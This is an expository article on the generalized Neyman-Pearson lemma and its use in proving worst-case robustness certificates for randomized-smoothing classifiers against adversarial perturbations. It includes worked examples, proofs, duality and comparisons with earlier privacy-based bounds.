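# The Generalized Neyman-Pearson Lemma and Worst-Case Bounds on Changes of a Classifier's Prediction

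## What is being bounded when a perturbation might change a classifier's answer?

The generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma is a theorem of mathematical statistics that describes how to minimize or maximize one integral while holding several others at prescribed values. In machine learning, researchers use it to bound how far a small change to an input can shift the prediction of a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. They measure a few facts about the classifier near the input, then use the lemma to find the least favourable classifier that agrees with those facts. The real classifier agrees with them too, so it can do no worse. When there is only one measured fact, the original lemma of 1933, here called the classical lemma, is enough, and it leads to a short formula for classifiers that take a majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

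### Perturbations, noise and the smoothed classifier

Concern about small input changes goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they made a neural network misclassify images by adding perturbations that people can hardly see. They found each perturbation by searching for the change that most increased the network's error, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of the image classifier GoogLeNet by shifting each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

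Random noise of the same size does much less damage. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why with a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. That shift grows with the number of pixels, whereas random changes mostly cancel. The weakness remains after more than a decade of work on it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines a standard network that labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but none once an attacker may move each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

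Stronger attacks later broke many proposed defences, so withstanding one attack does not prove that a classifier is robust. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a proof of robustness for a classifier built from another one, the base classifier f. The proof uses only the class that f returns for each input. To classify an input x, one makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, runs f on the noisy copies and takes the most common class. The smoothed classifier g is the ideal version of this procedure, with infinitely many copies. At x it returns the class with the highest class probability, which is the probability, over the noise, that f returns that class.

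The size of a perturbation δ is its Euclidean length r = ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel from black to white, or change each of a thousand pixels by 8/255. The smoothing noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards against.

Let p be the class probability of the predicted class at x. If that class still has probability above one half at x + δ, the other classes together have less than one half, because class probabilities add up to one, so none of them can overtake it. The perturbation therefore cannot cause a class flip, which is a change in the smoothed classifier's predicted class. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) also relies on this point. The converse, that a class flip must occur once the probability falls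 below one half, holds only when there are two classes. With three, the predicted class can drop to 0.4 and still win against 0.3 and 0.3.

The lemma bounds the class probability, a number between 0 and 1. Comparing that number with one half then gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer changes. Suppose that the class probability is 0.8 at x and 0.6 at x + δ. The base classifier returns some other class on 20% of the noisy copies at x and on 40% at x + δ, but the smoothed classifier gives the same answer at both inputs. The 40% is not the chance of a class flip, because for a given f, σ, x and δ the answer either changes or stays the same. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) write in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that smoothing turns "probabilistic class separation under Gaussian noise into a deterministic robustness guarantee". Chance enters only because the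 class probability p has to be estimated from a finite sample of noisy copies, about 2,000 model runs per input in their experiments, and the estimate can be off.

A certificate is a proved lower bound on the predicted class's probability at every allowed perturbed input. It succeeds if the bound exceeds one half, and the certified radius is the perturbation size up to which it succeeds. A failed certificate is inconclusive, since the smoothed classifier may still keep its answer. Such a method is sound but not complete.

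### The unknown is the classifier

We can estimate the class probability at x + δ for one chosen δ by adding noise there and counting the classifier's predictions. But an attacker may choose any δ up to the permitted size, and we can't check infinitely many of them. Looking inside the network doesn't help much either. Cohen and colleagues thought it computationally infeasible to reason in any sophisticated way about a large network's decision boundary.

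The defender chose the noise, so there is an explicit formula for the density of noisy copies around x, here q₀, and around x + δ, here q₁. The defender knows only one number about the classifier, p. We therefore fix the perturbation and search for a bad classifier, whereas an attacker takes the classifier as given and searches for a bad perturbation.

To state the search precisely, let ψ(z) be the chance that the point z receives the predicted class. For an ordinary base classifier ψ(z) is 1 where f returns that class and 0 elsewhere, but the search admits every function with values between 0 and 1. The problem is then:

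minimise ∫ ψ(z) q₁(z) dz over all ψ with 0 ≤ ψ(z) ≤ 1, subject to ∫ ψ(z) q₀(z) dz = p.

The integrals against q₀ and q₁ are the class probabilities before and after the perturbation, respectively. The equation is a local constraint that requires every candidate to match the class probability measured at x. The true base classifier corresponds to one of the candidates, so its class probability at x + δ cannot lie below the minimum. The minimiser is usually called the "worst-case classifier", though Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing*, call it the least robust classifier with the given probability at x.

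A real base classifier has no fractional values, and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as purely a proof device. Allowing them enlarges the set of candidates, which cannot raise the minimum, so the bound remains valid. It also makes that set convex. Since both integrals are linear in ψ, the search becomes a linear program with infinitely many unknowns, one for each point z. Linear programs of this kind have explicit solutions, and statisticians found the solution for a single constraint in 1933.

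### The classical lemma

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, considered a statistician who must use data z to judge between two hypotheses. The data have density q₀ under H₀ and q₁ under H₁. A test is a region of possible data, and the statistician rejects H₀ when z falls inside it. The statistician can err by rejecting H₀ when it is true or by accepting it when H₁ is true. Neyman and Pearson fixed the probability of the first error at α and looked for the region that minimizes the probability of the second. Their solution is the set of points where the likelihood ratio q₁(z)/q₀(z) is at least a threshold t, chosen so that the region has probability exactly α under H₀.

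The proof is an exchange argument that compares this region with any rival region that also has probability α under H₀. Removing the part they share leaves two remainders with equal probability c under H₀. The Neyman-Pearson region's remainder lies where the ratio is at least t, so its probability under H₁ is at least tc. The rival's remainder lies where the ratio is below t, so its probability under H₁ is at most tc. The shared part adds the same probability to both regions, so the Neyman-Pearson region has at least as much probability under H₁ as the rival and therefore misses H₁ no more often.

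To carry this over to classifiers, count every answer other than the predicted class as a rejection of H₀.

| Testing two hypotheses | Bounding a class probability |
|---|---|
| observed data z | noisy input z |
| H₀: z has density q₀ | noise around x |
| H₁: z has density q₁ | noise around x + δ |
| the test rejects H₀ | the base classifier returns some other class |
| probability α of rejecting a true H₀ | 1 − p |
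| probability of rejecting H₀ when H₁ is true | total probability of the other classes at x + δ |

The local constraint fixes the rate of false rejection at 1 − p. In the worst case, the other classes gain as much probability as possible at x + δ, which makes the classifier the most powerful test of level 1 − p. This classifier assigns the predicted class exactly where q₁(z)/q₀(z) ≤ t, with t set so that this region has probability p under the noise around x. Intuitively, as Scholten and colleagues explain, it keeps the predicted class at points that are likely under noise around the clean input and unlikely under noise around the perturbed one. Treating the classifier as a test also explains why a bound is possible without assumptions about f. When the two noise distributions overlap heavily, even the most powerful test can barely distinguish them, so no classifier can react strongly to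 the perturbation.

The region must contain probability p around x, but each point added to it may also add probability around x + δ. To keep the probability around x + δ as low as possible, the construction adds points in increasing order of the ratio q₁/q₀ until the total around x reaches p. If many points share the same ratio, as happens with noise on discrete data such as text, adding the last group in full may push the total past p, so ψ has to take a fractional value there. Delattre and colleagues treat this case as a fractional knapsack problem. With Gaussian noise, the points of any one ratio have probability zero, so ψ needs only the values 0 and 1, and allowing fractional values does not lower the minimum.

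### The Gaussian bound and its radius

For Gaussian noise the ratio has a simple form. Dividing the normal density around x + δ by the one around x cancels every quadratic term in z and leaves

q₁(z)/q₀(z) = exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²) ).

The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the perturbation. The ratio rises with that distance, so the points with ratio at most t form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The best regions in Neyman and Pearson's first worked example, a test for a shift in the mean of a normal population, also have flat boundaries perpendicular to the shift.

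Two short calculations remain. Under noise around x, the quantity δ·(z − x) is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σr. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For the half-space to have probability p, its boundary must lie at δ·(z − x) = σrΦ⁻¹(p). Under noise around x + δ the same quantity has mean r² and an unchanged standard deviation. The half-space therefore has probability

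Φ( (σrΦ⁻¹(p) − r²)/(σr) ) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

This is the lowest probability that the predicted class can have at x + δ. It exceeds one half exactly when the argument of Φ is positive, that is, when r is less than the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p). The bound does not depend on the direction of δ and decreases as r grows, so one calculation covers every perturbation shorter than the certified radius.

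Levine and colleagues plot the case p = 0.8 and σ = 1, where the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84. The bound is Φ(0.34) ≈ 0.63 for a perturbation of length 0.5, so the certificate succeeds, but it drops to Φ(−0.16) ≈ 0.44 at length 1, where the certificate fails. The worst-case classifier has a flat boundary 0.84 away from x, and when the perturbation moves the centre of the noise past this boundary, more than half of the noisy copies land on the wrong side. A higher class probability moves the boundary farther from x, so with p = 0.99 and the same noise the radius is 2.33.

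Doubling σ would double the radius if p stayed the same, but p usually falls because more noise makes inputs harder for the base classifier f to recognise. The theorem assumes nothing about f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy inputs reliably, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

They also proved a version for several classes that uses the runner-up's probability. If the top class has probability p_A at x and no other class has more than p_B, a perturbation of size r lowers the top class at worst to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and, by the same lemma, raises any other class at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These bounds are equal at r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). With p_A = 0.8, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 1, this radius is 1.06, compared with 0.84 from σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Most implementations still estimate only the top class and set p_B = 1 − p_A, which reduces the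 radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Researchers had already proved looser guarantees for smoothing with noise before 2019, when Cohen and colleagues first used hypothesis testing to find the worst-case classifier. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) credits them with the first provably optimal certificates for smoothing. Theirs was also the first certified defence to work on images as large and varied as those in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With σ = 0.25, their smoothed classifier was both correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 49% of ImageNet test images, and correct on 67% with no attack. With σ = 1, it was both correct and certified at radius 3 on 12%, and correct on 44% with no attack.

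The bound depends only on p, r and σ, and Zargarbashi and colleagues stress that it therefore applies to any model without modification. However, very different classifiers can receive the same radius. Suppose that one base classifier assigns the predicted class to a half-space and another assigns it to a ball centred on x, both with p = 0.8. At x, the class probability for the half-space falls towards the boundary at the steepest possible rate, while that for the ball has zero slope in every direction. Both classifiers get a radius of 0.84 when σ = 1. Measuring the slope at x would distinguish them and rule out the half-space as a possible worst case for the ball, but it would add local constraints to the minimisation, and the classical lemma allows only one constraint.

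## What does the generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma say, and why is it true?

The generalized lemma solves the same kind of minimisation as the classical lemma, but it allows any finite number of local constraints. Let f₀, f₁, …, f_m be functions of the noisy input z with finite integrals, and let c₁, …, c_m be given numbers. The problem is:

minimise ∫ ψ(z) f₀(z) dz over all ψ with 0 ≤ ψ(z) ≤ 1, subject to ∫ ψ(z) fᵢ(z) dz = cᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

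The subscript 0 marks the integral we minimise, so for a smoothed classifier f₀ is the noise density around x + δ, which was q₁ in the classical problem. The function f₁ is the density around x, formerly q₀, and c₁ is the measured class probability p. Each further pair fᵢ and cᵢ represents one more measured fact.

The lemma describes the minimiser with one number per constraint, called its multiplier. Suppose that a probability function ψ₀ meets all the constraints and that, for some multipliers k₁, …, k_m,

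- ψ₀(z) = 1 wherever f₀(z) < k₁f₁(z) + … + k_mf_m(z),
- ψ₀(z) = 0 wherever f₀(z) > k₁f₁(z) + … + k_mf_m(z),
- ψ₀(z) takes any value from 0 to 1 wherever the two sides are equal.

Then no other ψ that meets the constraints makes ∫ψf₀ smaller, so ψ₀ is a worst-case classifier.

Giving the predicted class to the point z adds f₀(z) to the total that we want to keep small and fᵢ(z) towards the i-th required total. The multiplier kᵢ is the weight on fᵢ(z), and the rule includes z when the weighted sum of the fᵢ(z) exceeds f₀(z). With one constraint, the rule becomes q₁(z) < k₁q₀(z), so k₁ is the threshold t on the likelihood ratio. With two constraints, no ratio fixed in advance ranks the points, because a point where f₀ is large relative to f₁ may still be included for what it adds to the second total.

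The functions f₁, …, f_m need not be probability densities, so they can take negative values and need not integrate to one. For example, if we know the difference between a class's probabilities under two kinds of noise, the corresponding fᵢ is the difference of the two noise densities, which is negative wherever the second density is larger. An fᵢ can also be the derivative of a density, which changes sign. This lets us later use a measured gradient as a constraint.

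### The proof

Write S(z) for the sum k₁f₁(z) + … + k_mf_m(z), and let ψ be any rival that meets the constraints. The proof rests on the product

(ψ(z) − ψ₀(z)) (f₀(z) − S(z)),

which is never negative. Where f₀ < S, the rule sets ψ₀ = 1. Since ψ is at most 1, the first factor is zero or negative, and the second factor is negative. Where f₀ > S, the rule sets ψ₀ = 0, so the first factor is zero or positive and the second is positive. Where f₀ = S, the product is zero whatever value ψ₀ takes.

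The integral of the product is therefore not negative either. Multiplying out and rearranging gives

∫ψf₀ − ∫ψ₀f₀ ≥ k₁(∫ψf₁ − ∫ψ₀f₁) + … + k_m(∫ψf_m − ∫ψ₀f_m).

Both functions meet the constraints, so ∫ψfᵢ = ∫ψ₀fᵢ = cᵢ and every bracket on the right is zero. Hence ∫ψf₀ ≥ ∫ψ₀f₀, which proves the lemma. The proof holds whatever the signs of the fᵢ and kᵢ.

Lehmann (1959), in *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, gives a second derivation that also shows how to find the minimiser. He starts with any multipliers and minimises ∫ψ(f₀ − S) subject only to 0 ≤ ψ ≤ 1. Each point can be settled separately, so the minimising ψ is 1 where f₀ − S is negative and 0 where it is positive. He then adjusts the multipliers until this ψ meets the original constraints. Among functions that meet them, ∫ψf₀ and ∫ψ(f₀ − S) differ by the fixed amount k₁c₁ + … + k_mc_m, so this ψ minimises both.

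Most of the computation goes into adjusting the multipliers kᵢ. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) uses the lemma with several noise distributions and describes fitting the kᵢ as a hard stochastic optimisation problem. Each trial set of multipliers requires new estimates of the integrals by random sampling, and the search may need many trials.

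### When an equality can become an inequality

A sample of noisy copies may show with high confidence that the class probability is at least 0.8, but not that it equals 0.8. The sign of the multiplier determines whether the lemma can use this lower bound instead of an exact value.

The sign of each multiplier determines how we can relax its constraint. Suppose that k₁ is positive and that we allow candidates ψ with ∫ψf₁ larger than c₁. The first term on the right of the proof's last inequality is then positive, so ∫ψf₀ ≥ ∫ψ₀f₀ still holds. So ψ₀ still minimises ∫ψf₀ when we relax the constraint from "equal to c₁" to "at least c₁". If k₁ is negative, we can relax it to "at most c₁" by the same reasoning. If k₁ is zero, we can drop the constraint. Lehmann states the result for maximisation, where nonnegative multipliers permit "at most".

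With a single constraint and two densities, k₁ is a threshold on a ratio of densities and never has to be negative, so a certificate based on the classical lemma can use a lower estimate of p without further checks. Ettedgui and colleagues state their version only for positive multipliers and "at least" constraints. They therefore don't have to fit the multipliers exactly, because ∫ψ₀f₀ is still a valid lower bound if the rule's ψ₀ matches or falls short of each measured probability. In general, though, adding a constraint can make any multiplier negative, including the one attached to p.

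### From one side condition to several

The multiplier was already part of the 1933 proof. To find the best region w for rejecting H₀, Neyman and Pearson used the calculus of variations, which studies how an integral responds to small changes in a curve or a region. They looked for the unconstrained minimum of P₀(w) − kP₁(w), where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities of w under the two hypotheses, and then chose the constant k to give the required error rate. Moving the boundary of the best region slightly cannot lower this expression, so they concluded that p₀ = kp₁ at every boundary point. The exchange argument then showed that the region where p₀ ≤ kp₁ is the best one. Since their k multiplies the density under H₁, it is the reciprocal of the threshold t.

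Neyman and Pearson needed a second side condition for unbiased tests. A test is unbiased if it rejects a false hypothesis at least as often as a true one. Suppose that the hypothesis is θ = θ₀ and that the true value may lie on either side. An unbiased test at level α must then satisfy two conditions at θ₀. Its rejection probability must equal α, and the derivative of that probability with respect to θ must be zero, because the probability is smallest there. The function f₂ in the second condition is the derivative of the density with respect to θ, which is positive for some data and negative for others. Lehmann works this out for a family of distributions that includes the normal. With the added condition, the solution is a test that rejects outside an interval instead of on one side of a threshold. In his notes, Lehmann credits a 1936 paper by Neyman and Pearson on unbiased tests with extending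 the lemma to more than one side condition.

Machine learning authors often cite a later source for the generalized lemma. Ettedgui and colleagues, for instance, attribute it to *A Generalization of the Neyman-Pearson Fundamental Lemma* (Chernoff and Scheffe, 1952). That paper goes further than smoothing usually requires, because it keeps the m constraints but maximises a function of several integrals, such as a ratio of two probabilities, instead of a single integral. *On the Fundamental Lemma of Neyman and Pearson* (Dantzig and Wald, 1951) had presented the version with a single integral and m constraints a year earlier, and already named it after Neyman and Pearson.

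### When do multipliers exist?

The lemma shows that a function of the right form is a minimiser, but not that such a function exists. Dantzig and Wald settled two questions that Neyman and Pearson had left open. They proved that a best region exists whenever at least one region meets the constraints, and that, under a mild restriction, every best region obeys the multiplier rule except on a set of points with zero volume.

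They worked with regions, for which ψ is 0 or 1 everywhere. Lehmann also allows fractional values, which makes the argument easier to picture. To show that a minimiser exists, we take a sequence of functions that meet the constraints and whose values of ∫ψf₀ approach the lowest possible value. By a compactness theorem, there is a subsequence and a limit function ψ, also between 0 and 1, such that the subsequence's integrals against each of f₀, …, f_m converge to those of ψ. The limit therefore meets the constraints and attains the lowest value.

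Whether multipliers exist depends on where the measured values lie within the set of possible ones. Each probability function ψ gives a point (∫ψf₁, …, ∫ψf_m) in m-dimensional space. Let M be the set of all such points. With one density, M is the interval from 0 to 1. In general M is convex, which means that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. This is because a weighted average of two probability functions is another probability function, whose integrals are the same weighted average of theirs. M also contains its boundary. If the measured point c = (c₁, …, c_m) lies outside M, no classifier could have produced it, so at least one of the measurements must be wrong.

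Adding ∫ψf₀ as a vertical coordinate gives a set N that is also convex. The points of N directly above c form a vertical segment, and its lowest point is the worst case. This point lies on the boundary of N, and every boundary point of a convex set has a flat surface through it with the whole set on one side. If this surface is not vertical, its slopes in the m horizontal directions are the multipliers. N then lies on or above the surface, so the worst-case function minimises ∫ψ(f₀ − S) over all ψ without constraints. It must therefore be 1 where f₀ < S and 0 where f₀ > S, except on a set too small to affect any integral.

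The surface has slopes unless it is vertical. A vertical surface would cut the horizontal space along a flat boundary through c, with all of M on one side. This cannot happen when c is an inner point of M, meaning that M has points around c in every direction. So at inner points, multipliers always exist and every minimiser follows the rule.

At a boundary point they may not exist. Take Gaussian noise and suppose that the class probability p is exactly 1. The only candidate is ψ = 1 everywhere, up to sets of zero volume, so the worst case after the perturbation is also 1. For the rule to produce this ψ, we would need q₁(z) ≤ kq₀(z) at almost every z. But the likelihood ratio grows without limit in the direction of the perturbation, so no finite k is large enough. For p below 1 the multiplier is

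k = exp( rΦ⁻¹(p)/σ − r²/(2σ²) ),

and it tends to infinity as p approaches 1. The failure does little harm in practice, since a finite sample cannot prove that p equals 1 and the certificate uses a value slightly below it. Close to the boundary, however, the multipliers can be large.

The multiplier kᵢ is the slope of the lower surface of N, so it measures how fast the worst-case bound changes as cᵢ changes. With σ = 1, a perturbation of length 0.5 and p = 0.8, the formula gives k ≈ 1.34, so raising p to 0.81 should raise the bound by about 0.013. Under the Gaussian formula, the bound rises from 0.634 to 0.647.

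### The lemma as a linear program

Like the classical problem, this minimisation is a linear program with infinitely many unknowns. If we divide the noisy inputs into finitely many cells and replace the integrals by sums, it becomes an ordinary linear program whose unknowns are the values of ψ in the cells.

George Dantzig, who introduced linear programming in 1947, had earlier worked on the Neyman-Pearson lemma as a graduate student of Neyman at Berkeley. In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* (Dantzig, 1981), he recalls mistaking two famous unsolved problems in statistics for homework and solving them. One was the question about the lemma, and he later published his solution with Wald. Dantzig explains that, in today's terms, this part of his thesis proved that multipliers exist for a linear program over a continuum of variables, each between zero and one.

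The proof also influenced how people solve linear programs. Each cell contributes a column containing its values of f₁, …, f_m and f₀, and the set N consists of all the sums formed by adding any fraction of each column, from none to all. In his later memoir *Linear Programming*, Dantzig writes that this column geometry persuaded him that the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the set of solutions, would be efficient. He had rejected the method when he pictured the problem by rows.

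Every linear program has a companion problem, its dual, whose unknowns are the multipliers. To derive it here, take any numbers k₁, …, k_m and any ψ that meets the constraints. Adding and subtracting S gives

∫ψf₀ = k₁c₁ + … + k_mc_m + ∫ψ(f₀ − S).

The last integral is smallest when ψ is 1 wherever f₀ < S and 0 elsewhere. If (a)₊ denotes a when a is positive and 0 otherwise, it follows that

∫ψf₀ ≥ k₁c₁ + … + k_mc_m − ∫(S − f₀)₊.

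The right-hand side no longer contains ψ, so we can write it as D(k), a function of the multipliers. D(k) is a lower bound on the worst case for every choice of multipliers, and the dual problem is to maximize it. This replaces the search over all probability functions with a search over m numbers. D is also concave, so any local maximum is a global maximum.

When c is an inner point of M, the largest value of D equals the worst case, and the multipliers that attain it are the slopes of the flat surface under N. For Gaussian noise with p = 1, D(k) is the integral of the smaller of kq₀ and q₁. This integral rises towards 1 as k grows but never reaches it, so the dual gives the right bound only in the limit.

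Because of duality, a computer that stops before finding the best multipliers still returns a valid bound, provided that it has not underestimated the integral in D. Stopping early only makes the certificate weaker. Duality also gives a simple check on any proposed solution. If ψ meets the constraints and D(k) = ∫ψf₀ for some k, then ψ and k are both optimal.

Dantzig learned of duality only after writing the thesis, from the mathematician John von Neumann, when they first met on October 3, 1947. Dantzig sketched a linear program on the blackboard, and von Neumann lectured for an hour and a half on the theory of such programs, which he conjectured to be equivalent to the theory of games. Dantzig wrote up a proof of duality for colleagues at the Pentagon, dated January 5, 1948, and believed it to be the first rigorous one.

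### One constraint as a knapsack problem

With one constraint and finitely many cells, the linear program is the fractional knapsack problem. Each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to pack the greatest total value into a knapsack that can carry a limited weight, where packing part of an item is allowed. The solution is to take items in decreasing order of value per unit of weight and to cut the last one so that it fits.

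For a classifier, packing a cell means assigning it to a class other than the predicted one. A cell's weight is its probability under noise around x, its value is its probability under noise around x + δ, and the knapsack's capacity is 1 − p. The value per unit of weight is therefore the likelihood ratio. Packing cells in decreasing order of this ratio leaves the predicted class on the cells where the ratio is lowest, which is the classical rule.

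In a small example, noisy inputs fall into four cells. Within each cell, all the noise distributions spread their probability over the inputs in the same way, so only the share ψ of the cell that receives the predicted class matters. The measured probability of that class at the clean input is 0.8.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability around the clean input, f₁ | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
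| probability around the perturbed input, f₀ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| likelihood ratio f₀/f₁ | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 4 |
| worst-case ψ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The knapsack has a capacity of 0.2. Cell 4 has the highest ratio, so we include all of it, which uses 0.1 of the capacity and adds 0.4 to the value. Cell 3 has the next highest ratio, but only half of it fits, which uses the remaining 0.1 and adds 0.15. The other classes can therefore reach a probability of 0.55 after the perturbation, leaving 0.45 for the predicted class. This is below one half, so the certificate fails.

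The multiplier k₁ is the ratio of the cell that was cut, 1.5. In the dual, k₁f₁ exceeds f₀ by 0.5 in cell 1 and by 0.25 in cell 2, but not in the other two cells, so D = 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.45, which confirms the answer.

Cutting cell 3 in half makes sense only because the cell contains many inputs. If each cell were a single input and the base classifier always gave the same answer to it, ψ would have to be 0 or 1 in every cell. The only set of cells with a clean probability of 0.8 would then be cells 1, 2 and 4. Their probability after the perturbation is 0.7, so the fractional bound of 0.45 would be far too pessimistic. Without fractions, the problem becomes the 0–1 knapsack problem, for which taking items in order of their ratios is not guaranteed to be optimal. According to Delattre and colleagues, researchers have used both versions of the knapsack problem to certify defences of language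 models.

### A second measurement in the four-cell example

Suppose we also test the base classifier under a second noise distribution at the clean input. This distribution gives the four cells probabilities f₂ = (0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5), and the classifier returns the predicted class with probability 0.75. The previous worst case, ψ = (1, 1, 1/2, 0), would give only 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45 in this test, so we can rule it out. Cells 1 to 3 have total probability 0.5 under the second noise. Even if the classifier returned the predicted class everywhere in them, the remaining 0.25 would have to come from cell 4, so at least half of cell 4 must receive the predicted class. This constraint is especially useful because the perturbed noise falls in cell 4 more often than in any other cell.

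To find the new worst case, we look for two multipliers. Suppose that the rule leaves cells 3 and 4 tied, so that both may take fractional values. The ties require

0.2k₁ + 0.1k₂ = 0.3 and 0.1k₁ + 0.5k₂ = 0.4,

which gives k₁ = 11/9 and k₂ = 5/9. In cell 1 the sum k₁f₁ + k₂f₂ is about 0.656, well above f₀ = 0.1, and in cell 2 it is about 0.422, above f₀ = 0.2. The rule therefore sets ψ = 1 in both. The two constraints then determine the fractions in the tied cells:

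0.2ψ₃ + 0.1ψ₄ = 0.8 − 0.7 and 0.1ψ₃ + 0.5ψ₄ = 0.75 − 0.4.

The solution is ψ₃ = 1/6 and ψ₄ = 2/3. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the guess about the ties was right and ψ = (1, 1, 1/6, 2/3) is a worst-case classifier. Its probability after the perturbation is

0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3/6 + 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.617.

The certificate now succeeds, although neither the classifier nor the perturbation has changed.

The dual gives the same value. The weighted measurements sum to (11/9) × 0.8 + (5/9) × 0.75 ≈ 1.394. From this we subtract the excess of k₁f₁ + k₂f₂ over f₀, which is about 0.556 in cell 1, about 0.222 in cell 2 and zero in the tied cells. The difference is 0.617, so no probability function consistent with both measurements can give a lower value.

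The bound depends on the result of the second test. The table keeps the class probability at 0.8 and varies the probability measured under the second noise.

| Measured under the second noise | Worst-case ψ | k₁ | k₂ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | (0.8, 1, 0.9, 0) | 4 | −5 | 0.55 |
| 0.45 | (1, 1, 1/2, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | (1, 1, 1/6, 2/3) | 11/9 | 5/9 | 0.617 |
| 0.92 | (1, 0.6, 0.6, 1) | −1 | 5 | 0.80 |

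The worst-case classifier under the first constraint alone already scores 0.45 on the second test, so a result of 0.45 adds nothing and the second test's multiplier can be zero. A higher or lower result raises the bound. Above 0.45, the bound first grows at the rate 5/9, and the certificate succeeds once the result exceeds 0.54. With the class probability fixed at 0.8, every classifier scores between 0.425 and about 0.933 on the second test. Near the upper limit, the bound grows at the rate 5, nine times the initial rate.

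When the result is 0.75, both multipliers are positive, so we only need to know that the two probabilities are at least 0.8 and 0.75, respectively. When the result is 0.43, the second multiplier is negative, so for the bound of 0.55 we must know that the second probability is at most 0.43. If we knew only that it was at least 0.43, the classifier that scores 0.45 would be allowed again and the bound would fall to 0.45.

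When the second result is 0.92, the multiplier of the class probability p is negative, so a higher p at the clean input lowers the bound. If the true p were 0.81 instead of 0.8, for example, the worst case would be 0.79 instead of 0.80. With more than one constraint, it is therefore not always safe to replace p with a lower estimate and treat that estimate as exact.

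## In what sense are the resulting bounds tight?

A lower bound is tight if some classifier that agrees with the measured facts attains it. Nobody can then prove a higher bound from the same facts, since the proof would also have to hold for that classifier. The lemma always supplies such a classifier, the worst-case classifier ψ₀. With Gaussian noise, p = 0.8 and σ = 1, the prediction of its smoothed version changes at the certified radius of 0.84. A method that certified a radius of 0.85 from p = 0.8 alone would be wrong about this classifier.

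*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) first finds the lowest class probability at a single perturbed input and then takes the lowest value over all inputs within a given distance. Both steps are minimisations and their order doesn't matter, so the bound for the whole region is tight too. But it is tight over all measurable classifiers, which include functions that no training procedure would produce. A better bound may be possible if we know more about the base classifier, for example that it is a decision tree.

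### Earlier bounds and where they lose

As Lee and colleagues recount, Lecuyer and colleagues used differential privacy to derive the first certificate for smoothing, and Li and colleagues improved it with Rényi divergence. Cohen and colleagues improved on both with a tighter guarantee. We can see how much looser the first two are by applying each idea to the same example.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the randomised output of a database. Here the input x takes the place of the database and its noisy copy is the output. Let P₀(A) and P₁(A) be the probabilities that a noisy copy falls in a region A under noise around x and around x + δ. A privacy guarantee consists of two numbers, k ≥ 1 and η ≥ 0, such that every region A satisfies

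P₁(A) ≤ kP₀(A) + η.

Privacy researchers usually write k as e^ε. If A is the region where the base classifier returns a class other than the predicted one, then P₀(A) = 1 − p, so the predicted class still has probability at least 1 − k(1 − p) − η after the perturbation.

For a given k, the smallest valid η is ∫(q₁ − kq₀)₊. With this η, the bound equals the dual function D(k), and k is the multiplier of the classical lemma. The privacy bound is therefore exact if we use the smallest η and choose the best k for the measured p. For p = 0.8 and a perturbation of length 0.5, the best choice is k ≈ 1.34 with η ≈ 0.10, and the bound is 0.63. If we keep this pair for an input with p = 0.95, the bound is 0.84, although the exact value is 0.87. But most of the loss comes from using too large an η. The textbook formula for Gaussian noise, η = 1.25 exp(−(σ ln k/r)²/2) for ln k below 1, is convenient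 but gives a value far above the smallest. With this formula, even the best k gives a bound of only 0.29 for p = 0.8 and length 0.5.

Rényi divergence measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging a power of their likelihood ratio. For an order α other than 1, it is

(1/(α − 1)) ln ∫ q₁(z)^α q₀(z)^(1−α) dz,

which equals αr²/(2σ²) for our two Gaussians. Grouping the noisy inputs by the class they receive cannot increase the divergence. The class probabilities before and after the perturbation must therefore be at least this close to each other, and the lowest probability that satisfies the condition is the certificate. For this bound to be exact, the likelihood ratio would have to take one value throughout the predicted class's region and one other value everywhere else. Under Gaussian noise it varies from point to point, so no classifier attains the bound.

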